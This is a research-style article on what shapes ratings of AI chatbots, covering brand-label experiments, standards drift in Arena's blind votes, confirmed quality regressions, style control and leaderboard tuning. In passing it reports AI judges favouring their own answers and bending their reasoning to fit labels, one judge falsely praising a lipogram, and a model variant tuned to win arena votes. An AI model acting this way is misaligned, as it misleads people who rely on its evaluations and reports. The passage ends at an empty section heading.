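All of this is weak evidence about whether people favour one AI brand over another. In a vote between ChatGPT and Gemini, both answers come from an AI, so any general dislike of machine writing counts equally against both. People can also love or hate AI writing whatever they think of the individual companies. Much of the penalty seems to come from a feeling that a poem should be written by a person with something to say. Few people want that from an explanation of a spreadsheet formula, and chatbot users already know that a machine will answer.

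### Real chatbot brands

The obvious experiment is to label identical answers with the names of real chatbots at random and ask people to rate the answers. Very few such studies, if any, appear to have been published.

The studies closest to a direct test don't separate the effect of the brand from that of the answer. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students on a digital circuits course compared answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They knew which model had written each answer and chose which two to compare. The researchers wanted this setup because it resembles how students really use AI, but it means we can't tell whether a student who preferred ChatGPT liked the name or the answer. The models also differed in class, since the Claude model was a Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models, while ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.2 Pro.

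The researchers could have measured the brand's effect by swapping the names for half the students, though 24 people would have been far too few. About 390 independent votes for each assignment of the names would be enough to detect a name that shifts an even vote to 55–45. Recruiting that many people online is cheap. It's odd that such a basic effect remains unmeasured when arenas have collected millions of votes.

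Anyone who runs the experiment should look at more than the average effect, which could be zero even if the name changed many individual votes. For example, Grok's owner, Elon Musk, divides Americans politically, so Grok's name might raise ratings among some people and lower them among others. An arena whose voters leaned one way politically would still get a distorted ranking.

The experiment would also have to separate people who use a brand from people who have only heard about it. Developers who use Claude daily may react to the name based on years of experience, so a single result for the effect of the Claude label would mix the two groups.

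### A model's country of origin

There is better evidence about the effect of a model's country of origin, which a brand can reveal. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, ran a randomised experiment with 403 US adults in April 2026. Half read about "DiscoveryAI", a new American model, and half read an otherwise identical description of "ZhengheAI", a new Chinese one. Participants said how much they trusted the model, then debated with it for three rounds about either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. Both models were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's view.

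Before the debate, people who had read about the Chinese model gave it lower scores for "human-like trust", which covers honesty and concern for users, than the other group gave the American model. The gap was 0.26 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the American model would report more of this trust about 57% of the time. The two groups gave practically identical scores for "functionality trust", which covers whether the model is competent and does its job.

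The label had no detectable effect on how far participants changed their views in the debate. They moved about ten points towards the AI's position on a scale from 0 to 100, and about as far for the Chinese model as for the American one. The study was large enough that a difference of more than about 0.28 standard deviations is unlikely. Inattention can't explain the result, because the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't recall the model's name and country afterwards.

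Liu and colleagues measured trust only before the debate. Afterwards they asked whether the model had been objective, which is the nearest thing in the study to a rating of its answers. The two groups didn't differ significantly on objectivity, but a small difference remains possible. Because the questions before and after were different, the study can't quite show that labels stop mattering once people have seen some answers. Measuring the same kind of trust twice would have shown whether the initial gap closed.

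The model's name changed along with its country, so American readers may have trusted it less partly because the name "Zhenghe" was unfamiliar. Both companies were also invented. The name of a real Chinese company such as DeepSeek might have a larger effect, because the company already has a reputation, shaped partly by news stories about censorship and security.

Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign chatbots. Most were young, and many were students. On a five-point scale, respondents gave DeepSeek 3.44 and ChatGPT 3.18 for affective trust, or emotional comfort with the system. The scores for cognitive trust, which concerns competence and reliability, were much closer, at 3.58 for DeepSeek and 3.50 for ChatGPT.

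The gap was larger among people with more confidence in their government. Among respondents with little confidence in Chinese institutions and their AI policies, affective trust was 3.20 for DeepSeek and 3.11 for ChatGPT. Among those with a lot of confidence, it was 3.68 and 3.25. Beliefs about the maker's country seem to have affected judgements of the product, but the survey compared two different chatbots without swapping their names, so there are other possible explanations. DeepSeek may write better Chinese, and mainland users have to get round restrictions to reach ChatGPT. People who trust the government may also use DeepSeek more, or for different things.

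Both studies found that a model's nationality affected its perceived warmth more than its perceived competence. Americans doubted the Chinese model's intentions but not its ability, and Chinese users felt closer to DeepSeek but rated the two products almost equally reliable. If that pattern holds more widely, a model's country should have little effect on ratings of code or maths solutions and a larger effect on ratings of divorce advice or answers about Taiwan. Neither study tested this, because participants did not rate individual answers.

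### AI judges

Developers often use language models instead of people to grade answers, and some experiments have tested how swapping brand names affects the models' grades. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each write ten short blog posts. The same three models then judged all the posts with no labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. The "Claude" label raised scores and the "Gemini" label lowered them. Labels changed the share of votes for a post's author by up to 50 percentage points, but changed ratings for qualities such as coherence by no more than 12.

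Votes can swing much further than ratings without being more biased, because a small preference for a name is enough to decide the winner when answers are nearly equal. This may explain the difference between 50 and 12, since one of the researchers read all the posts and found them hard to rank. Arena voters are in the same position when two leading models give almost equally good answers, except that they don't see the names.

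The size of these swings is uncertain because there were only 30 posts and the paper gives two conflicting figures, 45.3% and 12.0%, for how often Gemini chose its own posts without labels. The cause is also unclear. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge shown real model names may be favouring itself or responding to a model's reputation. Reputation probably plays some part, since Gemini gave the highest score in the dataset to ChatGPT's posts under Claude's name, which a preference for itself would not explain.

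*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found that showing models' names hardly changed how much they favoured their own answers. Eight newer models answered medical questions from doctors, then ranked all the answers, including their own. Across 200 questions, models ranked their own answers an average of 1.24 places higher than the other models did when names were hidden, and 1.15 places higher when names were shown. Every model favoured its own answers even with the names hidden, probably because it responded to familiar features of style.

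These results conflict less than they seem to. Ansari and colleagues measured only how much higher a judge ranks its own answer than the other judges rank it. If the name "Claude" moved Claude's answer up one place in all eight rankings, Claude's own ranking and the average of the others would rise together, and the measure wouldn't change. The study shows that names add little to self-preference, but it leaves open whether a name can raise an answer's rank with all judges. The medical answers also differed more clearly in quality than the blog posts did. One model came first in 69% of the rankings, so a label was less likely to change the winner.

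AI judges can't stand in for people in this research. When Haverals and Martin gave people and AI judges the same passages, the gap between correct and swapped labels was 34.3 points for the AI judges, two and a half times the gap for people. The models also changed their reasons to fit the label. When the labels were swapped in a further test with 14 models, about 30% of the arguments about whether a text obeyed its rules switched to favour the other text. GPT-4o Mini praised a lipogram by GPT-4 for leaving out the letter "e", although the text contained it.

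## How experience of better chatbots makes people judge old ones more harshly

Users of almost every popular chatbot have complained that it "got dumber". In the summer of 2023, many users believed this about GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. OpenAI's Peter Welinder denied it and guessed that heavy users start to notice problems they had missed before, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"*. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) was also sceptical and suspected that GPT-4's flaws had become easier to see once it was no longer new.

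A chatbot's ratings can fall because the chatbot changed or because the people judging it did. Ordinary ratings can't separate the two causes, because the model behind a product's name, its users and their questions all change at once. The label experiments kept the answer the same and varied the name. To test whether judges change, researchers have to keep the models the same, hide their names and collect ratings over time.

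### Where a person's standard comes from

According to expectation-confirmation theory, which the marketing researcher Richard Oliver set out in 1980, people are satisfied when a product does at least as well as they expected. Someone who expected a chatbot to solve eight problems out of ten will be disappointed with seven, while someone who expected five will be pleased. Satisfaction is affected more when a product falls short of expectations than when it exceeds them. Researchers who apply the theory to software usually measure what people expect of the product they are using, and how that changes as they use it.

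Adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson proposed in 1964, holds that people judge a thing against a reference point that pools all the similar things they have experienced. In a simple version, the reference point is an average. Suppose someone has read 100 chatbot answers with an average quality of 60, and then reads 100 more with an average of 80. Their reference point rises from 60 to 70, so an answer of quality 65 that would once have pleased them now disappoints them.

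Better answers from any chatbot can make a person judge other chatbots more harshly. Someone who uses Claude for a few months may find ChatGPT worse when they go back to it, even if ChatGPT hasn't changed. Psychologists call the overall pattern a hedonic treadmill, in which people's standards rise as things improve, so they end up about as satisfied as before.

Ratings of an unchanged product can also fall when nobody's standards have risen. Researchers studying online reviews have found that early buyers tend to like a product more than later buyers do, so the average falls as later buyers add their ratings. A study of rising standards therefore has to follow the same raters over time.

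### Repeated votes on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues found suitable data in a log of Arena's blind votes, released in August 2024 by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site. Each entry lists the two models, the verdict, the time, the language and length of the prompt, and a code derived from the voter's network address. The log doesn't include the text of the questions or answers.

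The analysis included only votes between two models that do not change over time. These were 33 dated versions that companies publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The analysis excluded 23 names, such as "gemini-pro", that could refer to a changing model. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, from May 2023 to August 2024.

Over those 15 months, the average rating of models on Arena rose by 245 points. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often as before, pressing "both are bad" in 19.4% of all battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

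To test whether voters had become harsher, Chen and colleagues compared each pair of models only with itself at other times. Their regression has the form

BothBad = α(pair) + β × months + γ × (features of the prompt) + error

BothBad is 1 if the voter pressed "both are bad" and 0 otherwise. Each pair has its own constant α, which accounts for how good its two models are. Only some versions include the prompt features. The coefficient of interest, β, is the monthly change in the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair.

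The constants are needed because the mix of pairs can change from month to month. Suppose voters reject a strong pair 10% of the time in January and 12% in February, and a weak pair 30% of the time in January and 32% in February. If Arena mostly shows the weak pair in January and the strong pair in February, the overall rejection rate falls even though voters became harsher on both. With the constants, the regression would still give a β of two percentage points.

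The estimate was 1.71 percentage points a month, on an average of 17.1%, with a standard error of 0.18. The standard error allows for events that affect all the votes in one week, such as a big news story. Ignoring such events would have more than halved it.

The straight-line estimate of 1.71 points a month probably overstates the rise over the whole period. It implies a rise of about 26 points over 15 months, but when the researchers estimated each month separately, August 2024 was only 17.8 points above May 2023. Voters cast 92% of the votes in 2024, when the rise was faster, so the line mostly reflects those months. Arena also tested most pairs only briefly, and about half the votes came from pairs it tested for roughly two months or less. The researchers therefore had to estimate the full rise from many short, overlapping periods. Among the few pairs that Arena tested for at least six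 months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

A simpler check, which needs no regression, compares the same pairs of models in two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each period. Voters rejected all fourteen more often in the second period, and the average rejection rate rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. If each pair's rejection rate were as likely to fall as to rise, and the pairs were independent, this would happen about once in 16,000 tries. The pairs aren't fully independent, since some share a model, but chance is still a poor explanation. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month.

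### Rejections rose but the winners stayed the same

The extra rejections came from comparisons that would otherwise have had a winner. Each month, the share of votes with a winner fell by 1.62 points, while the share of ties hardly changed.

When voters picked a winner, they chose the higher-rated model about two thirds of the time. In 2024 this share had a trend of 0.00 percentage points a month. Given sampling error, it could have risen or fallen by up to 1.9 points over the full seven and a half months, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. If voters had become careless, their choices should have moved towards 50:50. The share should also have changed if only one model in a pair had got worse.

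The relative judgements were less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when few people voted and Arena had a small set of early models. It later recovered about half of that loss. The evidence that rankings hold while standards rise therefore comes from the 2024 votes.

### Returning voters and newcomers

A change in who votes can't explain the whole rise, because the rise also appears when voters are compared with their own earlier votes. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 network addresses that cast votes over at least a month, which were 6% of the addresses but supplied 29% of the votes. Within the same address, "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.90 points a month, slightly more than in the full data.

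That estimate could still be wrong if a voter's liking for a particular pair affects the result. The researchers therefore looked at cases in which one address judged the same pair again more than a month later. There were only 11,642 such votes, and the rise was 2.30 points a month, give or take about 1.3.

Everyone in an office or student residence may share one network address, so a new resident who dislikes chatbots would look like an existing voter who had become pickier. But this could explain the whole result only if the newer people at thousands of addresses were consistently harsher than the ones before them.

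Newcomers became harsher as well. Using only the first recorded vote from each address, the researchers found that "both are bad" votes rose by 1.25 points for each month later that a voter arrived. By August 2024, a newcomer was 11.6 points more likely to reject a given pair than a newcomer in May 2023. Most of these people had presumably never voted on Arena before, so they must have brought the higher standard with them. They might have picked it up from ChatGPT, a colleague's demonstration or the news. Alternatively, the later arrivals may have been more critical people to begin with, which can't be ruled out from these votes.

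### Harder questions, altered service and a new page

Voters might also press "both are bad" more often because the answers got worse. The models' files stayed the same, but people could have asked harder questions, companies could have changed how they ran the models, or Arena could have changed its page. Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate on many subsets of the votes to test these possibilities.

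| Votes used | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
| --- | --- |
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Easy, one-question conversations in English | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Open-weight models | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
| Only within periods between changes to Arena's page | 1.03 |

Once people learn what chatbots can do, they may well give them harder work, and this is the most plausible rival explanation for the rise. A language model had already labelled the difficulty of every prompt using the same criteria. Adjusting for these labels, and for language, length and whether the prompt involved code or maths, reduced the rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points.

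This is only limited reassurance, because the recorded prompt features together explain only about 2% of the variation in votes. Unrecorded features could matter more. The researchers calculated their possible effect by assuming that they are as strongly related to the trend as the recorded ones. On that assumption, the rise would disappear if all prompt features, recorded and unrecorded, explained 23% of the variation, about twelve times as much as the recorded ones do. If they explained 10%, a rise of about one point a month would remain.

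Comparing votes on identical questions would be more convincing, but the log doesn't include the text of the questions. Among prompts marked as very common in the log, the rise was 1.61 points a month, but there were too few votes to rule out no rise at all. Harder questions could therefore explain part of the rise, though it would be surprising if they explained all of it.

A fixed version of a model can also give worse answers when a company changes how it runs the model. In August 2025 a faulty update to the software that runs Claude Opus 4.1 lowered the quality of some answers for 56.5 hours, as Willison noted, although the model itself hadn't changed. A company can also change a model's hidden instructions or the maximum length of its answers.

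Chen and colleagues looked for changes in how the models were served by checking the length of their answers. Only eight of the 40 models they checked gave answers of stable length. Answers from one version of GPT-4 became about 4% shorter each month, and answers from Meta's Llama 3 70B about 6% longer. Among the stable models, the rise was about a third smaller than in the full data. Changes in service may therefore explain some of the main estimate, but the data for the stable models also cover a different period, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

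Changes to Arena's voting page are easier to rule out as the cause of the rise in "both are bad" votes. Arena's programmers changed the page's code 56 times, and these votes kept rising between the changes. The jumps at the eleven major changes were no larger on average than those at dates with no major change.

### Correcting for the drift with frozen pairs

Eighteen of the frozen models had at least 10,000 votes spread over at least four months, and "both are bad" votes rose significantly for seventeen of them. Almost every company that watched only its own model would have concluded that the model was getting worse.

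If the drift is common to all the models, votes on some of them can be used to correct the votes on others. For each of the eighteen models, Chen and colleagues used all the frozen pairs that didn't include it to estimate how far rejections had risen by each month. They subtracted this rise from the rejection rate for the model's own pairs and checked whether any trend remained. For example, if rejections of a model's pairs rose from 15% in January to 22% in June, while rejections of the other pairs rose by six points, the model's corrected rise would be one point.

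The correction cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month, though three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. The drop in the average is good evidence against a separate fault in each model. It doesn't identify the common cause, because harder questions across the whole site would also increase rejections of every pair.

To check whether its chatbot has declined, a company can keep an old, unchanged version in its tests and have people rate both without seeing their names. If approval of the two falls by the same amount, the new one probably hasn't got worse, whatever caused the drop. Saved answers to fixed questions would be a stricter reference, since people ask even an unchanged model new questions. Developers who train on "good enough" verdicts from several years face the same problem, because raters' standards change over time.

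Correcting for the drift isn't always right. If people now use chatbots for work that needs better answers, an old model serves them less well than it did, and the uncorrected rating reflects that. Chen and colleagues suggest that arenas publish both the corrected and uncorrected ratings.

### What may have raised the standard

The votes are consistent with the idea that better chatbots raise people's standards, but they don't establish it, because nobody recorded which other AI products the voters had used or what they had read about them. The average rating of Arena's models rose almost in a straight line over time (a correlation of 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over the same months, including news coverage and everyday use of ChatGPT, would fit the votes just as well.

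One recorded part of a voter's experience is the models they saw in their previous battle. Arena chooses these models, so they work like a small experiment. People did not press "both are bad" more often after seeing a strong model, as they would if a strong answer made the next ones look poor. When the better model in the previous battle was 100 points stronger, "both are bad" votes in the next one were 0.11 points lower, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

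This rules out a sharp contrast between one answer and the next, but it is little evidence for or against slow adaptation. Across months, a 100-point rise in the average model's score went with a rise of about 7.3 percentage points in rejections. If voters compared each answer with the average of their past 100, a single strong answer would raise rejections by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small for the test to detect.

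The evidence from the arrival of new top models is also mixed. Rejections of old pairs fell slightly when a new GPT-4 Turbo reached Arena in April 2024, then jumped by about five points when GPT-4o arrived in May. The largest jump, in August 2024, coincided with a surge of visitors.

Voters may also have become better at finding mistakes, as Welinder suggested about heavy users of GPT-4. In any given month, votes from addresses with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 points more likely to be "both are bad". Practice at spotting errors would produce this pattern and make later verdicts more accurate than earlier ones. The same pattern would appear if voters saw the same things but demanded more, in which case their verdicts would only be stricter.

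An experiment could separate these two possibilities by showing people saved answers, some with planted errors and others correct but plain. People who read more closely would mainly reject more of the answers with errors, while people with a higher threshold would also reject more of the plain ones. To test whether better chatbots are the cause, researchers could first have half the participants use a strong model for a few weeks and the other half use a weak one.

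Arena's voters are also people who enjoy comparing AI models. They probably try new ones early, so their standards may rise faster than those of casual users. The votes end in August 2024, before most of today's chatbot users had seen a model that works through a problem before answering. The rise can't continue at the same rate indefinitely, since a pair that starts at 17% rejections would reach 100% in about four years. It is unknown whether the rise has slowed or whether the rapid progress of 2026 has sped it up.

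### Complaints about real changes

Sometimes the users are right. The most influential evidence for their side in 2023 came from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. (Lingjiao Chen is not the Chen of the Arena study.) GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March version had usually worked through the problem in steps, as instructed, but the June version skipped the steps and answered "No" to almost everything, which is right half the time if half the numbers are prime.

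The first draft of the paper tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this made a change in the model's default answer look like a loss of ability. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither version could tell the two apart.

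The revised paper included composite numbers and still found a large fall, but the choice of numbers may explain much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30 to prevent shortcuts. The revised paper drew from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those are even or end in 5. The March version could easily recognise these as composite, while the June version no longer benefited from instructions to think in steps.

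Between March and June, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version added formatting marks around the code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52% in March. People who copied code from a chat window therefore got better programs, but most of the answers failed for companies that fed them directly into other software.

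The share of opinion-poll questions that GPT-4 answered also fell, from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June, so users who complained that it refused more often were describing a real change. But James Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell whether GPT-4 had got better or worse in general.

The Arena study also includes the two versions of GPT-4, as separate frozen models. People who used the plain name "GPT-4" moved from one version to the other when OpenAI updated it, so they could experience a decline that the Arena study was designed to exclude. The same complaint can reflect both rising standards and real changes in the model.

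Companies have since confirmed some declines. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three faults in its systems lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One fault sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

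Anthropic's tests missed the problem, and the early complaints were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. If 0.8% of answers are faulty and each gets a thumbs-down it wouldn't otherwise have got, the thumbs-down rate rises by less than one percentage point. On Arena, rejections of unchanged models rose by more than that every month. The fault was much worse for the people it reached, because once one of their requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too.

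Claude Code had another bad period in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March the company reduced how long the model thinks by default, because long waits made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Users found Claude forgetful and repetitive until the fix on 10 April.
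- On 16 April it told the model to write less. One of the company's tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and it withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Again, neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. Willison (2026), who had doubted the complaints about GPT-4, accepted that these had a real basis.

OpenAI found a less clear-cut answer when users of its programming tool, Codex, complained in autumn 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), by Tibo and the Codex team, reported no single large fault but several small ones, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It also reported that people were using Codex differently. They were connecting more outside tools, and more sessions had become so long that the program had to summarise the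 conversation and start again from the summary, with performance falling each time. These people could get worse results from the same model without having become pickier.

A user may also get a different model from the one they chose. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, paying customers complained that a smaller model was answering them under the name of a stronger one. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI's staff didn't confirm this, but said the company may temporarily limit access to some models because of activity on an account. For developers who pay for direct access, a model can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Kirgis and colleagues examined ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. By the second test,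 the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

These cases can't show what share of complaints is justified, because companies mostly publish an investigation when they have found something. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice from 27 October, announced only that the company was looking into a possible problem.

The timing and breadth of a decline in ratings can help distinguish rising standards from a fault. Rising standards should lower ratings slowly and for all chatbots, while a fault usually starts on a particular day and affects one product. The faults in spring 2026 affected Claude Code but not the same models when developers used them directly. If Anthropic had asked people to rate unnamed answers from both each week, a growing gap would have suggested a problem with the product, however picky the raters had become.

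## What blind arena votes measure when the name is hidden

Arena's visitors vote before they learn which models wrote the two answers, so seeing a company's name can't directly affect their votes. This removes the label effects that researchers measure by swapping the names on identical texts. But voters may still guess the name from an answer's style, or prefer a style because they are used to it. The ranking also depends on who votes and what they ask.

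### Recognising a model by its style

The easiest way for a voter to find out which model wrote an answer is to ask it. Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site by Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues describe a filter that removes answers containing a model's name. A voter who learns a name can't use it in the next battle, because Arena draws two new models after every vote.

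A filter for names leaves the style of an answer intact. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had AI models read stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies and name the source without a list of candidates. The best performer, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but for only 35.1% of the texts from the other eight companies. It rarely identified the exact version, and did so for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

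The people best at identifying the models gave similar reasons for their choices. They associated GPT models with hedged claims and aphorisms, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with clichés and strings of adjectives.

Recognising which model wrote a text is easier with a short list of candidates. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) describes a classifier trained to do this with political analyses. On a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed texts and false alarms, the classifier scored 0.945 for Gemini, the hardest model to recognise. Claude, with no training for the task, scored 0.70 overall, where random guessing would score 0.20. When Fleisig and colleagues attributed real Arena answers to open-weight models, they were right more than 80% of the time. For proprietary models, their success rate was roughly 40–50% or a little higher.

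People are probably much worse than software at recognising a model from its writing, but nobody seems to have measured how often Arena's voters know which model they are reading. Someone who uses Claude every day may well recognise it, while a casual visitor may not notice any difference between companies' models. Arena could measure this by asking a random sample of voters to guess the names after they vote and before the site reveals them.

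Even if few voters recognise a model, they could change its place near the top of the ranking. Suppose one voter in ten recognises a famous company's model and chooses it over an equally good rival 60% of the time, while the other voters split evenly. The famous model then wins 51% of the votes, which adds about 7 points to its rating. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 50 points separated the first model on Arena from the fiftieth in May 2026, so 7 points could move a model several places.

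Voters can also guess the wrong model. Desai and colleagues' three strongest detectors attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training models on Claude's answers, which would explain the resemblance. A voter who admires Claude might favour Kimi K3 without having heard of it.

### Arena's unpublished votes on named models

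Arena also lets visitors pick two models by name and vote on their answers, so it could have measured the effect of names years ago. Its published data seem to leave those votes out. At the launch in 2023, Zheng and colleagues logged everything visitors did but analysed only votes cast with the names hidden, and they released 4,700 of these. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) added 33,000 conversations from the first months. It lists the contents of each record in detail and doesn't mention votes on named models. Chen and colleagues describe the 1.8 million votes in the August 2024 log as blind.

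Arena says it still collects named votes for research. There appears to be no published comparison between them and the blind ones.

Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because people who pick two models by name may differ from people who vote in blind battles, and may ask different questions. Arena could avoid this problem by showing the names to a random half of voters in ordinary battles. The site was already getting about 5,800 votes a day in August 2024. By pooling all battles between OpenAI's models and other companies' models, it could probably collect enough votes in less than a week to detect a five-point shift.

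### Familiar styles

A voter can prefer a familiar style without recognising the model. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years may think of its way of laying out an answer as normal.

Familiarity did not appear to give ChatGPT a big advantage in a blind test in the United States, where roughly nine in ten chatbot users use it. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, showed 117 American AI users unnamed answers from four leading models. The answers explained an economic concept, drafted an email to a manager and helped someone choose between two holidays. When the participants then picked a model, 35.0% chose Gemini, 30.8% Grok, and 17.1% each ChatGPT and Claude. With no preference, each model would get 25%.

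This is some evidence against a large advantage from familiarity, but each model supplied only three texts, so a single dull holiday plan could have lost ChatGPT many votes. Karim suggests that ChatGPT has a style that users recognise and value, because the people who chose it offered to pay more if they liked its writing. But only 20 people chose it, and Karim didn't ask anyone to identify a model.

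### Adjusting votes for length and formatting

Many voters like long, neatly formatted answers, whoever wrote them. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024) introduced style control, which adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. They measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists:

log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headings + γ₃ × bold + γ₄ × lists

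Each β is a model's strength, and each γ is the amount by which voters reward a feature. Style control estimates them all together from the votes. It can separate the two because a model's answers vary in length, and the model may win more often with the longer ones. Suppose a model leads a rival by 40 points, and 30 of those points come from voters rewarding its usually longer answers. Its lead after style control is 10 points.

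Length mattered far more than the other three features in LMSYS's first results. Two smaller models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Controlling for style can change a model's rank a lot. In 2025, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, an arena that collects comparisons during ordinary conversations, ranked 22 models and settings with and without style control. Models share a rank if the comparisons showed no clear difference between them.

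| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 | 21 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 17 | 11 |

Style control uses a regression to estimate which model would win if both answers had the same length and layout. The adjusted ranking isn't always more useful than the raw one, because a longer answer may win by covering a case that the shorter one leaves out, and the regression removes some of that benefit along with the benefit of padding. It also doesn't adjust for features it doesn't measure, such as flattery, humour and a confident tone.

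### The Llama 4 variant that Meta tuned for the arena

In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models with an Arena score that put one of them, Maverick, in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The public version came 32nd when Arena tested it. In a podcast remark that Willison quotes, Mark Zuckerberg later said that the released model "has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down".

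Voters saw no name on either version, so Meta's reputation can't explain the gap. Much of it probably came from writing style. In battles that Arena published, the experimental version gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The two versions may also have differed in ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style. Still, Meta is unlikely to have had a much more capable Maverick and released the worse one.

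*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena before the launch. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allowed this, since it lets companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels and see the results. If a company then publishes only its best score, part of that score is luck.

If a company submitted 50 identical copies of a model, and each copy got 3,000 votes against equally good rivals with a third of the votes tied, chance alone would give the copies' scores a standard deviation of about 5 points. On average, the luckiest copy would score about 12 points too high. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts this gain at about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks as new votes come in after the release.

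The same calculation gives about 10 points for 27 copies, which is far too little to lift a model from 32nd place to second. But if the versions really differ, testing also helps a company find the one voters like best. New votes won't remove that advantage, because the voters' preference is real. The votes alone can't show whether that version is also better for people with work to do.

Singh and colleagues also objected that Arena's data went mostly to a few large companies. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

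Access to the data could help a company train for the kinds of questions that Arena's visitors ask. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on the ArenaHard test by up to 112%. Arena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions with an AI judge and no human votes, which is a good reason not to expect a 112% gain on the leaderboard. But ArenaHard's questions come from Arena's visitors, so a model that improves on them would probably do somewhat better with human voters too. Some of this gain would be a real improvement for anyone who asks similar questions.

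Companies also use Arena to compare a new version of a model with the old one, but the standard ratings can mislead them. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that votes between versions of the same model were more one-sided than Bradley–Terry ratings predict, with log-odds 1.37 times as large as predicted. The pattern was weaker between different sizes of a model. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

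One likely reason is that two closely related models write similar answers, so voters judge them by the few differences. When voters compare a Claude answer with a Gemini answer, differences in taste can lead them to opposite choices. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, but a company checking whether its new version is an improvement should still look at direct votes between the two versions instead of the difference between their leaderboard scores.

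### Who votes and what they ask

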